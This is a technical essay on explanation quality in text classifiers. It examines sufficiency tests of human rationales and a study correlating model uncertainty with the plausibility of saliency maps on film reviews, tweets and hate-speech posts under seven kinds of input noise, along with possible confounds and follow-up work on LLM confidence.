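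They found the opposite problem in Wikipedia comments, where the model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so an empty rationale seems perfectly sufficient for that label. To correct for this, they compare the fall in confidence when the model sees only the rationale with the fall when it sees an empty text. If confidence is 0.95 for the full text and 0.93 for both the rationale and an empty text, the small loss of 0.02 doesn't show that the rationale supports the label.

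Training a model on rationales can test the effect of unfamiliarity more directly. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, trained BERT on full texts, then tested it on rationales alone. Accuracy fell from 89.7% to 73.9% on e-SNLI and from 90.2% to 89.4% on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. On MultiRC, which tests reading comprehension, it rose from 68.1% to 73.9%. Replacing the unmarked words with a mask token instead of deleting them lowered accuracy on all three datasets. After additional training on rationales, masking and deletion gave nearly identical results. Both keep the same marked words, so the original difference between them must have come largely from the form of the input.

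Kamp and colleagues found that deletion and masking gave similar sufficiency scores, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across datasets for BERT. Unfamiliar input could still affect the scores, because both deletion and masking could produce text that is strange to the model. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a gentler test that hides a fraction of each word's embedding according to the word's importance. This test can't help much with ordinary human rationales, which mark each word as either included or excluded.

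Additional training on rationales raised accuracy on e-SNLI to nearly 100%, probably because the rationales reveal the label. Annotators followed different instructions for each label and marked close to 40% of the words for entailment but 16% for neutral pairs, so a model could learn to guess the label from the number of marked words. Carton and colleagues therefore argue that the test underestimates rationales without this training and overestimates them with it. For e-SNLI, this gives a range from 74% to almost 100%.

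Lower confidence on a rationale doesn't necessarily mean worse predictions. In the 2020 experiments on MultiRC, RoBERTa's confidence fell by about 0.15 on average when it saw only the rationale, yet its accuracy increased.

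## Uncertainty and plausibility under noise in five language models

Marjanović and colleagues measured uncertainty and plausibility on the same texts to find out whether a model's highlights get worse when it is uncertain. They trained five language models on ordinary labelled data, then damaged the test texts with typos, odd spellings and missing words, which should make the models less certain. On film reviews, higher uncertainty went with slightly worse highlights, as they expected. On tweets and hate speech, the highlights tended to match human reasons better when the models were less certain.

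### Models and annotated texts

Marjanović and colleagues trained each of five models on three tasks and tested it on texts in which at least two people had marked the important words. Three of the models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, have 110 to 125 million parameters. The other two, GPT-2 medium and OPT-350M, have about 350 million and read text only from left to right.

| Test set | Task | Training texts | Annotated test texts | Accuracy of the five models (%) |
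|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment of film reviews | 67,349 | 62 | 91–96 |
| SemEval-2013 | sentiment of tweets | 4,133 | 1,659 | 91–94 |
| HateXplain | hate speech in social media posts | 15,383 | 1,142 | 66–70 |

The SST-2 accuracies are for the full evaluation set, not just the 62 annotated sentences. Marjanović and colleagues removed neutral texts from SemEval and HateXplain because highlighted words may not be enough to explain a neutral label. The HateXplain models still seem to have three possible labels (hateful, offensive and normal), since the training set is as large as four-fifths of all labelled posts, including normal ones. Their maximum entropy is therefore higher than in the two sentiment tasks.

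The three test sets also differ in what the annotators marked. The 62 film-review sentences come from Hummingbird, a collection that Hayati, Kang and Ungar (2021) built for *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?* They asked three workers per text to highlight the words that gave them the impression of a style, such as positive sentiment or politeness. The workers agreed on 73.2% of the labels on average, but on only 27.7% of the words. Hayati and colleagues had also used BERT's probabilities to pick texts with a pronounced style. If this favoured sentences with a clear sentiment, the 62 sentences vary less in uncertainty than ordinary reviews, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

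For the tweets, five workers marked every word or phrase that conveyed an opinion (Nakov, Kozareva and colleagues, 2019, *SemEval-2013 Task 2*). A word became part of the rationale if two-thirds of the workers had marked it. The workers did not have to pick out the reasons for the tweet's overall label. If a tweet praises a concert and complains about the queue, both opinions belong to the rationale, even though the label can only be positive or negative. A saliency map that ranks only the praise highly would then score lower, although it might explain the label "positive" well.

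For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) asked two or three workers to mark the parts of each hateful or offensive post that justified its label. The workers marked about 5.5 words per post, and posts in the whole dataset average 23.4 words. Agreement on the labels was only 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About 73% of the hateful and offensive posts came from the social network Gab, although Marjanović and colleagues describe the dataset as compiled from Twitter.

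The low accuracy on HateXplain may partly reflect these disputed labels. Eilertsen and colleagues' newer model disagreed with the given label on 597 of 1,922 test posts (31.1%), and two reviewers judged 335 of those to be problematic. Some were derogatory about a group, but the dataset labels them as normal. The disputed labels also affect the correlations below, because most of the correlations cover only texts that the model classified correctly. On HateXplain, that leaves out roughly a third of the posts, some of which the model may have classified sensibly.

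### Seven kinds of noise

Marjanović and colleagues illustrate the noise with the film-review sentence about "an artful intelligent film". The table shows what happens to two of its words.

| Noise type | Change to the word | "artful" | "intelligent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | a token that stands for a hidden word | hidden | hidden |
| Unknown | a token that stands for an unknown word | unknown | unknown |
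| Character insertion | one extra random letter | artfuVl | intDelligent |
| Character swap | one random letter in place of another | artfjl | intellhgent |
| Keyboard typo | a neighbouring key in place of one letter | artdul | intelligegt |
| "l33t" | digits and symbols that resemble the letters | @r7fu1 | 1n7311193n7 |
| Synonym | a related word | disingenuous | sound |

The synonym row shows that this kind of noise can change a sentence's meaning. "Artful" can mean cunning, and "disingenuous" turns praise into criticism. If a model then changes its prediction to negative, the new prediction may be correct for the altered sentence, but the study would count it as an error.

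The synonyms come from two public dictionaries of related words. If a word has no synonym, the program may use a more general or more specific word, such as "fruit" for "berry". Separate rules cover everything else in a tweet. A name becomes another name, "7" becomes "seven", a web address becomes a random one, and a comma may become a dash.

It is not entirely clear how many words this method changes. Marjanović and colleagues write that they could replace only about 16.2% of the words in the Hummingbird texts and 18.4% in SemEval. If so, synonym noise stayed far below its nominal level of 95%, which would help explain why it did so little damage. But they describe these words as mainly rare words, slang and unreadable hashtags, which sounds more like the words they could not replace.

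The noise affects 5, 10, 25, 50, 70, 80, 90 or 95% of the words. At 25%, three of the thirteen words in the example change. At 5%, a text with fewer than 20 words stays the same, because 5% of its length is less than one word. Many of the film-review sentences in SST-2 are that short, so we can learn little about SST-2 from the 5% level. Even at 95%, at least one word stays intact.

The order in which words are damaged also matters, and the study compares three:

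- The random order picks words by chance and keeps those words damaged as the level rises.
- The human order starts with the words that annotators marked and continues by part of speech.
- The gradient order starts with the words whose replacement should change the model's output most, according to HotFlip, a method that estimates this from gradients.

Seven noise types, eight levels and three orders give each text up to 168 damaged versions. For every version, Marjanović and colleagues recorded the model's prediction, its predictive uncertainty and its epistemic uncertainty under Monte Carlo dropout. They also computed average precision for four saliency methods: Guided Backpropagation, InputXGradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They left out methods such as LIME, which approximate the model and so add their own instability.

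Marjanović and colleagues describe the noise as a way to simulate epistemic uncertainty, since the models were not trained on it. This description fits "@r7fu1", which a person can read and a model could learn to read, better than it fits masking. Much of the uncertainty that masking causes is aleatoric. When "artful", "intelligent" and "well-established" are hidden, nobody can tell whether the sentence praises the film, and more training data would not help.

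### Average effects on accuracy and uncertainty

Accuracy fell steeply as the noise increased, for all five models on all three datasets. Masking generally reduced accuracy the most, followed closely by the unknown-word token. Synonyms and keyboard typos reduced it the least. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that a synonym barely changes the model's internal representation of the text because pretraining has given related words similar embeddings.

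Damaging human-marked words reduced accuracy more than damaging random words or words chosen by HotFlip, except at very high noise levels, where little of the text is left. It also had the largest effect on uncertainty and plausibility. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that the marked words faithfully indicate what the models use, and cite this as support for plausibility as a measure of quality.

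The result is good evidence that the models depend on many of the same words as people. The comparison with HotFlip is less impressive, because HotFlip's gradient order was clearly more damaging than the random order only at the 5% level. The human order also benefited from ranking the unmarked words by part of speech. Once all the adjectives, adverbs, verbs and nouns were damaged, more noise had no effect until almost no words were left intact.

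Uncertainty usually rose with noise, but more slowly than accuracy fell. The clearest case is BERT on film reviews in l33t spelling, where accuracy dropped steeply while both uncertainty measures rose little or not at all. RoBERTa had the same problem more generally. Its accuracy on SST-2 fell as much as the other models' did, but its uncertainty rose only slightly. GPT-2 was much more uncertain than the other four throughout.

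On HateXplain, some noise even made the models more certain. Spelling words in l33t strongly reduced accuracy and plausibility but lowered the uncertainty of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and OPT. The mask and unknown-word tokens also lowered it. The models may have defaulted to one label when they could no longer recognise the words, as the classifier of Wikipedia comments did when it predicted "no attack" for an empty text.

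This was an exception, however, as noise in this study usually reduced confidence. In earlier work, input reduction and scrambled sentences had left models about as confident as before, or more so. Marjanović and colleagues point out that those experiments altered whole words and sentence structure, but masking also removes whole words. A more important difference from input reduction is probably that the noise here also alters words the prediction depends on.

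### Average effects on plausibility

Plausibility also fell as noise increased, though less consistently than accuracy. The decline was typically steepest for Integrated Gradients, and for BERT it was steep with every method. SmoothGrad's plausibility did not change with noise for GPT-2 and OPT. Marjanović and colleagues relate this to SmoothGrad's maps for these two models, which were stable and matched the human rationales poorly from the start.

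Some of the decline comes from how the study measures plausibility. The annotators marked words in the original text and did not see the damaged versions. Suppose a person marked "artful" and "intelligent", and masking hides both. A saliency map would have to rank the two hidden words above every legible word to get an average precision of 1. If it ranks "film", "genre" and "confines" first and the hidden words fourth and fifth, its average precision is (1/4 + 2/5)/2 = 0.33. A random ranking would score about the same, although the map may describe the model's prediction accurately.

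Typos do not raise this difficulty. A reader who marked "artful" would presumably also mark "artdul", so a low score for the damaged text still means that the map does not match the reader's choices. The same applies to l33t. The results for these kinds of noise are therefore easier to interpret than those for masking, where the marked words are no longer visible.

### Correlations for individual texts

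Average curves can't show whether uncertain predictions have poor highlights. Noise could raise uncertainty on some texts and lower plausibility on others, and both averages would still move in the expected directions. Marjanović and colleagues therefore calculated Spearman's ρ between uncertainty and plausibility across individual texts, first for clean texts alone and then with noisy versions included, using only correct predictions both times. A third calculation covers texts with 90 or 95% noise and includes wrong predictions too.

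Each cell below gives the lowest and highest of 20 correlations, one for each combination of five models and four saliency methods, with their mean in brackets. A negative value means uncertain predictions had worse highlights.

| Test set and type of uncertainty | Clean texts | Noisy texts included | 90–95% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, predictive | −0.21 to 0.12 (−0.02) | −0.15 to −0.004 (−0.09) | −0.17 to 0.09 (−0.06) |
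| SST-2, epistemic | −0.37 to 0.04 (−0.12) | −0.38 to −0.07 (−0.23) | −0.32 to −0.01 (−0.14) |
| SemEval, predictive | 0.18 to 0.25 (0.22) | 0.12 to 0.17 (0.15) | 0.06 to 0.11 (0.09) |
| SemEval, epistemic | 0.18 to 0.25 (0.22) | 0.12 to 0.17 (0.15) | 0.07 to 0.11 (0.09) |
| HateXplain, predictive | 0.26 to 0.57 (0.41) | 0.11 to 0.45 (0.30) | −0.09 to 0.14 (−0.01) |
| HateXplain, epistemic | 0.21 to 0.57 (0.39) | 0.10 to 0.45 (0.28) | −0.09 to 0.13 (−0.01) |

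The expected negative correlation appears only on the film reviews. On SemEval and HateXplain, the correlation for correctly classified texts is positive for every model, saliency method and uncertainty measure. Marjanović and colleagues attribute this to noise in the training data.

The size of the correlation on HateXplain depends heavily on the model. For predictive uncertainty on clean posts, the average correlation over the four saliency methods is 0.52 for ELECTRA, 0.48 for RoBERTa, 0.44 for OPT, 0.33 for GPT-2 and 0.27 for BERT. Accuracy explains little of this variation, since all five models are within four points of each other. On SemEval, the same averages are between 0.20 and 0.24.

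### How strong the correlations are

Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. The highest correlation on SemEval, 0.25, accounts for about 6% of the variation. The highest on HateXplain, 0.57, accounts for about a third, and the strongest negative correlation on SST-2, −0.38, accounts for about 14%.

If uncertainty and plausibility have a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, a correlation of 0.25 means that, of two randomly chosen texts, the one the model is less certain about has the better highlights about 58% of the time. At a correlation of 0.57, this rises to about 70%. At −0.38, the text the model is less certain about has the worse highlights about 63% of the time. So even with the strongest correlations in the study, someone who used uncertainty to judge the highlights on a single text would often be wrong.

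With an accuracy of around 92%, about 57 of the 62 film-review sentences enter the calculation for clean texts, so a correlation must be at least about 0.26 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Only two of the 40 clean SST-2 values pass this threshold, both for RoBERTa's epistemic uncertainty (−0.37 with Guided Backpropagation and −0.33 with InputXGradient). We would expect two by chance from 40 independent tests, although these tests are not independent because they share the same sentences.

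The clean film reviews in SST-2 therefore provide hardly any evidence of a negative correlation, but they don't rule out a moderate one. For the same RoBERTa maps from Guided Backpropagation, the correlation is 0.09 with predictive uncertainty and −0.37 with epistemic uncertainty. On SemEval, switching between the two measures changes no clean correlation by more than 0.006. The gap on SST-2 could reflect a real difference between the measures, but 57 sentences are too few to tell.

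There is stronger evidence for the positive correlations. With around 1,500 correctly classified tweets, any correlation above 0.05 is significant, and with nearly 800 HateXplain posts the threshold is about 0.07. Every correlation on clean data is well above these thresholds in both datasets.

### The effect of mixing clean and noisy texts

All 40 SST-2 correlations become negative once the noisy versions are included. Mixing texts with different amounts of noise can produce a negative correlation by itself, because noise usually raises uncertainty and lowers plausibility. The change therefore may not be stronger support for the expected relationship.

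Here is an invented example with three clean and three noisy texts:

| Text | Entropy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Clean 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Clean 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Noisy 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Noisy 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Noisy 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Among the clean texts, and also among the noisy texts, less certain predictions always have better highlights, so ρ is 1 in each group. Across all six texts, however, ρ is −0.54.

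In the real data, including noisy versions lowered the mean correlation by 0.07 to 0.11 on every dataset and for both uncertainty measures. This made every value negative on SST-2, while the correlations on the other two datasets stayed positive. The extra versions also add less information than their number suggests. With up to 168 versions of each sentence, there are more than 10,000 texts, but they all come from the same 62 sentences.

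Whether the mixed correlation is the right one depends on the use. Someone who runs a classifier on both clean and garbled text wants to know whether uncertainty identifies the texts with poor highlights, even if the garbling causes both the uncertainty and the poor highlights. But the noise in the study is far heavier than in most real text streams, with five of the eight levels damaging at least half the words. If the damage is visible, the user could also discount those highlights without checking the uncertainty.

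At 90 to 95% noise, nearly all the texts are equally damaged, so mixing noise levels can't explain the results. The types of noise still differ, though, and keyboard typos do much less harm than masks. On SST-2, the correlation between plausibility and epistemic uncertainty remains negative for all models and methods, at −0.14 on average. On SemEval, the average falls to 0.09.

On HateXplain, the average correlation falls to about zero under heavy noise, though GPT-2 still shows correlations between 0.09 and 0.14. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that the models can no longer identify the important words when so few are intact. They may be right, but the calculation for heavy noise also includes wrong predictions, and this change in sample could account for some of the drop. The models misclassify about a third of the clean HateXplain texts and presumably more of the damaged ones.

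### Repeated values in the correlation tables

The 20 combinations of model and method are not all independent. For OPT, Guided Backpropagation and InputXGradient have the same correlation to three decimal places in every comparison in the study, and Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also match each other. For example, on clean HateXplain posts, the correlation with predictive uncertainty is 0.459 for both methods in the first pair and 0.428 for both in the second.

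These methods calculate different scores, so identical results on three datasets are hard to explain. The identical results also fit poorly with the average effects, where noise typically reduced the plausibility of Integrated Gradients steeply but did not change that of SmoothGrad on OPT. Marjanović and colleagues do not comment on the repeated values. The calculation or the column labels may contain an error.

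For the other models, the values are close but not identical. On SemEval, the values for Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients differ by at most 0.004 for BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and GPT-2, as do those for InputXGradient and SmoothGrad. The values in each pair are also close on HateXplain once noisy texts are included. For ELECTRA, the correlations with predictive uncertainty are then 0.444 and 0.452 for Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, and 0.240 and 0.247 for InputXGradient and SmoothGrad.

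This also makes it hard to say which saliency method has the strongest link with uncertainty. Marjanović and colleagues report that SmoothGrad's correlations are typically much weaker after noise, while those of Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients are the strongest. On HateXplain, however, InputXGradient's correlations weaken about as much as SmoothGrad's, and on SemEval all the methods differ little.

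The main finding does not depend on these comparisons. The correlations on SemEval and HateXplain are positive in all five models and would remain so even if two of the four columns turned out to be duplicates. But the four columns provide less confirmation than four separate saliency methods would.

### Using uncertainty to judge highlights

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that current uncertainty measures do not reflect how good an explanation is for a given input, and call for a new measure that does. They suggest that the stability of the saliency map under light noise may reveal more about the model's performance.

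Their conclusion is right about the intended use of uncertainty, which is to trust the highlights on confident predictions and discount the rest. On HateXplain, this rule would tend to discard the better highlights. But a correlation of 0.57 is still informative, because someone who knew it was positive could apply the opposite rule to ELECTRA's predictions and do better than chance.

The correlations for SST-2 and SemEval point in different directions, even though both datasets involve positive and negative sentiment and all five models classify both with an accuracy above 90%. A user therefore could not have known in advance which rule to apply from the task or the accuracy alone.

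A user could find out by having people annotate a sample of texts. By the standard formula for sample size, about 50 correctly classified texts would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4, the average on clean HateXplain posts. Detecting a correlation of 0.22, the average on SemEval, would take about 170 texts. The user would have to collect some of the human rationales they had hoped to do without, but could then apply the result to every later prediction of the same model on similar texts.

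## Why uncertain models sometimes highlight better: the competing explanations

If we knew what causes the positive correlations on SemEval and HateXplain, we might be able to predict whether higher uncertainty goes with better or worse highlighting on a new dataset without paying annotators. Marjanović and colleagues propose that training on noisy text makes models better at picking out the important words when they are unsure. But the correlations could also come from the length of the human rationales, from disagreement among annotators, or from leaving out wrong predictions. In those cases, we could infer little from them about what the models have learned.

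### Training on noisy text

SemEval and HateXplain consist of social media posts with misspellings and slang, while Marjanović and colleagues describe the SST-2 training data as free of noise. Their hypothesis began as a narrower idea about HateXplain. People sometimes disguise insults by replacing letters with digits, so this "l33t" spelling might have become a clue to the label. Marjanović and colleagues read through the posts and found such spellings in the hateful and offensive classes but not in the normal one.

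The counts don't support this idea. Words that mix letters and digits make up 0.98% of the words in normal posts, and 0.70% and 0.91% in the other two classes. The cases in normal posts include harmless ones such as "WW2". At these rates, no more than about one post in five contains any such word. The saliency maps did not give damaged words extra weight either. Their correlation with the position of the noise stayed below 0.3 in absolute value, and for SmoothGrad with l33t it was slightly negative in most models. Marjanović and colleagues therefore make only the broader claim that noisy training data leads to a positive correlation.

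Marjanović and colleagues did not train any model both with and without noise, so their claim about noise relies on comparing three datasets that differ in many other ways. The clean dataset has about 16 times as many training texts as SemEval, and HateXplain is a much harder task with different instructions for annotators. They cite earlier work in which explanations became less uncertain as the training set grew, so size alone might matter.

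It isn't clear that SST-2 and SemEval differ. SST-2's average correlation for predictive uncertainty is −0.02. With about 57 correctly classified sentences, the 95% confidence interval around that average runs from about −0.28 to 0.24, which includes SemEval's average of 0.22. For epistemic uncertainty, the interval runs from about −0.37 to 0.15 and excludes SemEval's value. These intervals are rough because each average combines 20 related correlations. Only HateXplain, at about 0.4, clearly differs from SST-2 on both measures.

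The correlation also differs between models trained on the same data, with the same noise. On clean HateXplain posts, ELECTRA's average correlation is nearly twice BERT's. Training noise could still be necessary for a positive correlation, but something else must affect how strong it is. The number of passes through the training data, which ranged from one for OPT to six for GPT-2, could be one such factor. The published settings also list a single random seed for each model and dataset, so we don't know how much the correlation would change if the same model were trained again.

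Even a well-established positive correlation between uncertainty and highlight quality wouldn't show that noisy training improves highlights. Suppose a model trained on clean text has an average precision of 0.8 on confident predictions and 0.6 on uncertain ones. After training on noisy text, its average precision is 0.5 on confident predictions and still 0.6 on uncertain ones. The correlation changed from negative to positive only because the highlights on confident predictions got worse.

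The obvious experiment is to train two copies of a model on the same film reviews, with typos and odd spellings added for one copy, and compare the correlations and average precision on the same clean test texts. Training a third copy on a random 4,133 of the clean reviews (the size of SemEval's training set) would show whether the amount of training data matters. Marjanović and colleagues suggest training on deliberately damaged text as future work, but for a different purpose, to study how stable the saliency maps are under noise.

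The 62 annotated sentences would be too few for this experiment. By the usual formula for comparing two independent correlations, an 80% chance of detecting a change from −0.02 to 0.22 requires about 270 correctly classified texts, though perhaps fewer if both copies are tested on the same texts. *UNIREX*, in which Chan and colleagues train models to produce rationales, uses a version of SST whose training set also has human rationales, so more annotated reviews exist.

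### Noisy test texts with low uncertainty

Marjanović and colleagues offer a separate explanation for HateXplain. L33t spelling and the unknown-word token lower both uncertainty and plausibility for most models, so mixing clean and damaged posts can produce a positive correlation between the two.

This can't be the source of the correlation, because the correlation is already there before anyone adds noise. It is higher on clean posts alone than with the noisy versions included in 37 of the 40 combinations of model, saliency method and uncertainty measure. The three exceptions all involve BERT, whose correlation rises by at most 0.03 when the noisy versions are added.

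The explanation also doesn't fit GPT-2, the one model whose uncertainty these kinds of noise did not lower. Its correlations are positive both before and after noise is added. The explanation doesn't fit SemEval either, where uncertainty generally rises with noise. At most, it may help explain why the correlation on HateXplain stays as high as it does once the noisy versions are included.

### Longer rationales score higher by chance

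The average precision expected by chance rises with the share of words that annotators marked. To see how large this effect is, take a text of $N$ words, of which $R$ are marked. In a random ranking, a marked word is equally likely to have any rank $i$ from 1 to $N$. On average, $(R-1)(i-1)/(N-1)$ of the other marked words stand above it, so the expected fraction of marked words among the first $i$ is

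$$\frac{1}{i}\left[1 + \frac{(R-1)(i-1)}{N-1}\right]$$

The average over all ranks is the average precision expected by chance:

$$\text{AP}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1}{N}\left[H + \frac{(R-1)(N-H)}{N-1}\right], \qquad H = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{i}$$

For 20 words, $H$ is 3.60, which gives a chance level of 0.22 with two marked words and 0.57 with ten. If uncertain texts tend to have longer rationales, a positive correlation will appear even if the model highlights no better when it is unsure. In these three invented texts of 20 words, the saliency map always gets 30% of the way from the chance level to a perfect score:

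| Entropy | Marked words | Chance level | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

Spearman's ρ between entropy and average precision is 1, although the map does equally well on all three texts relative to chance.

Text length could also produce a positive correlation. With one word in ten marked, the chance level is higher for short texts: 0.29 for a text of 10 words and 0.18 for a text of 40. A model may also be less certain about short tweets because they contain less evidence.

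Random highlights can score high against the human rationales in a real dataset. On SST, Chan and colleagues measured the match by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random scores reached 44.9 out of 100 and Integrated Gradients reached 48.1, only 6% of the way from random to perfect. They had trained these models to give faithful explanations, so ordinary classifiers may differ. A separate model that learned from human rationales reached 85.8. When a saliency method is this close to chance, differences in score between texts may reflect how many words people marked more than how good the method's highlights are.

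Nobody has shown that uncertain tweets have longer rationales, but it is plausible for SemEval. The workers marked every opinion in a tweet, and conflicting opinions could both lengthen the rationale and make the model less certain. But a tweet full of praise also has a long rationale, and it should be easy to classify. In HateXplain, posts with several slurs might likewise combine long rationales with high confidence, which would produce a negative correlation.

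An effect of rationale length should produce similar correlations for every model and saliency method, because the number of marked words is the same for all of them. The SemEval results fit this prediction, with all correlations on clean tweets between 0.18 and 0.25. But rationale length would not make correlations identical to three decimals, as they are for pairs of methods on OPT, so the repeated values need another explanation.

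If rationale length were the only link between uncertainty and plausibility, and the relationships were roughly linear, the correlation between the two would equal uncertainty's correlation with length multiplied by length's correlation with plausibility. The 0.22 on SemEval could come from correlations of 0.4 and 0.55, which seem quite possible. The highest value on HateXplain, 0.57, would need something like 0.75 and 0.76. Length could therefore explain all of the correlation on SemEval, but probably only part of the strongest ones on HateXplain.

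The simplest control is to shuffle the saliency scores within each text, recalculate average precision, and correlate it with uncertainty, repeating this many times. Shuffled scores contain no information about which words mattered, so any remaining correlation must come from the length of the texts and their rationales. Researchers could run this check on the existing annotations.

Partial correlation goes further and estimates what is left once length is taken into account. With $r_{UP}$ for the correlation between uncertainty and plausibility, $r_{UL}$ for uncertainty and rationale length, and $r_{LP}$ for rationale length and plausibility,

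$$r_{UP \cdot L} = \frac{r_{UP} - r_{UL}\,r_{LP}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{UL}^2)(1-r_{LP}^2)}}$$

The average correlation on clean HateXplain posts is 0.41. If $r_{UL}$ were 0.5 and $r_{LP}$ were 0.6, both invented values, controlling for $L$ would reduce it to 0.16. Researchers would also need to control for text length. Noisy versions of the same text are not independent, so if the calculation includes them, researchers should estimate the margin of error by resampling the original texts, keeping all versions of each text together.

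### Disagreement among annotators

Some texts are hard for people as well as models. If annotators disagree about which words matter, the length of the merged rationale depends on the merging rule. Suppose three annotators each mark four words in a post of 20 words:

| What they marked | Words marked by anyone | Chance level | Words marked by at least two | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same four words | 4 | 0.31 | 4 | 0.31 |
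| One word in common, nine others marked once | 10 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.18 |

When workers disagree about which words to mark, the chance level rises if researchers keep every marked word but falls if they require a majority. SemEval kept only words that two-thirds of the workers had marked, which would tend to shorten the rationales of tweets on which workers disagreed and lower their scores. If the models were also less certain about those tweets, this would push the correlation between uncertainty and score toward negative. Disagreement about words therefore can't explain the positive correlation on SemEval through rationale length.

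Researchers could test this on HateXplain by calculating the correlation twice, once with every word that any annotator marked and once with only the words that a majority marked. Kamp and colleagues have already shown with hate-speech data that the choice of rule changes sufficiency scores. If the correlation were much higher under the first rule, the way researchers merged the marks would account for part of it. Researchers could also look only at posts whose label all the annotators agreed on. If the correlation disappeared there, that would suggest disputed posts were the cause.

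Both accounts require the model to be less certain about texts that people dispute. Work on large language models suggests that standard training weakens this link. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied sarcasm, sentiment and offensive posts, using datasets in which three to six annotators labelled each text. They trained Qwen-3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, and had them output a label and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. Training on the majority label alone led to predictions close to 0 or 1, even for many texts that divided the annotators.

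Their own method first trains the model to give a label, a written explanation and a confidence that reflects the annotators' agreement. At this stage, texts with high agreement count more when the model learns labels, and texts with low agreement count more when it learns explanations. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for good explanations and for confidence close to the share of annotators who chose each label. The table shows the average gap between that share and the confidence of Qwen-3:

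| Training | Sarcasm | Sentiment | Offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels only | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Labels, explanations and confidence | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Full method | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Most of the improvement comes from adding explanations and confidence to the training examples, not from the more elaborate steps that follow.

Lu and colleagues also report correlations of 0.61 to 0.71 between human and model probabilities for Qwen-3 trained on majority labels. These are less informative than they look, because they partly measure whether the model picks the right label. Suppose the shares of annotators who chose "positive" for four texts are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the model's probabilities for "positive" are 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01. The correlation is 0.86, although the model's confidence is 0.99 for the disputed texts and the clear ones alike. The average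 gap between the human and model probabilities is 0.24, similar to the gaps in the first row of the table.

The five models in the 2024 study also learned from a single label per text, so their confidence may be a poor guide to human disagreement. But overconfidence doesn't necessarily affect Spearman's ρ, since a model that is 99% confident about clear posts and 97% confident about disputed ones still ranks them in the right order. Lu and colleagues don't report how well confidence ranks texts by agreement. They measure a model's stated confidence rather than the entropy of its output probabilities, and their datasets have no words marked by people.

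Their human evaluation compares explanations written in sentences. On 300 test texts, two annotators rated the soundness of Qwen-3's explanations at 2.78 out of 5 before training and 3.73 after the full method. The model's expression of doubt and its explanations both improved, but it had also learned from reference explanations written by GPT-4o, which could account for the higher ratings. The evaluation compares two versions of a model, so it doesn't show whether explanations were better on the texts where the model was less certain.

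Measuring the two kinds of uncertainty separately, even imperfectly, could help to distinguish disagreement from other causes. Disputed texts should mainly produce aleatoric uncertainty, but the dropout entropy that Marjanović and colleagues used combines it with epistemic uncertainty. Researchers could instead correlate plausibility with each part of that entropy. The average entropy of the passes estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information estimates epistemic uncertainty. If only the average entropy correlated positively with plausibility, ambiguous texts would be a more likely cause than gaps in the model's knowledge.

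### Leaving out wrong predictions

Marjanović and colleagues calculated most of their correlations only for texts that the model classified correctly. This selection alone could produce a positive correlation. A model may need to rely on the right words to classify a text correctly when it is uncertain, whereas a shortcut may be enough when it is confident. Excluding the errors would then remove mostly poor highlights from the uncertain group, but both good and poor ones from the confident group.

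Here is an invented example with 200 texts. In each group, half the texts have good highlights (average precision 0.8) and half have poor ones (0.4):

| Group | Good highlights, correct | Poor highlights, correct | Mean before leaving out errors | Mean after leaving out errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 confident predictions | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100 uncertain predictions | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

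In this example, the model's accuracy is 70%, about the same as on HateXplain. Uncertainty is unrelated to plausibility when we include the model's errors, but the correlation is 0.17 when we leave them out.

Selection would also fit the drop in the HateXplain correlation under heavy noise, where the calculation includes wrong predictions, but the noise itself could have caused the drop. Selection alone seems too weak to explain a correlation of 0.5 on HateXplain, and it can have much less influence on SemEval, where the models misclassify only 6 to 9% of the tweets.

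Repeating the calculation on clean posts with the wrong predictions included would show how much selection contributes. But human rationales explain the label annotators chose, so they are a poor standard for judging the model's highlights when it predicts a different label. A user study by Chan and colleagues shows how misleading this comparison can be.

### How people judged the highlights

Chan and colleagues took 50 random test texts from SST and highlighted as many words in each as the human rationale contains. Five annotators first saw a text with its highlights and guessed which label the model had predicted. They then saw the predicted label and rated from 1 to 5 how well the highlights fitted it. When the highlights came from the human rationale, or the text had no highlights, a guess counted as right if it matched the text's correct label.

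| Highlights | Right guesses (%) | Fit with the label (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | not rated |
| Human rationale | 81.2 | 4.00 |
| UNIREX, separate model for highlighting | 83.6 | 3.96 |
| SGT+P | 80.8 | 3.64 |
| UNIREX, Integrated Gradients | 72.0 | 3.26 |
| A2R+P | 41.2 | 2.97 |

A2R+P first selects words and then classifies the text from those words. Its highlights matched the human rationales well by the automatic measures, but people guessed its label less often than chance. This happened because A2R+P often predicted the wrong label while its highlights supported the correct one. This is a good argument for the decision to leave out wrong predictions, even though doing so may distort the correlation.

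People also did better without highlights than with the human rationale highlighted. The highlights may have drawn their attention away from the rest of the sentence, or made them suspect that the model had misread it. Either way, highlights that closely match a human rationale don't necessarily help a reader.

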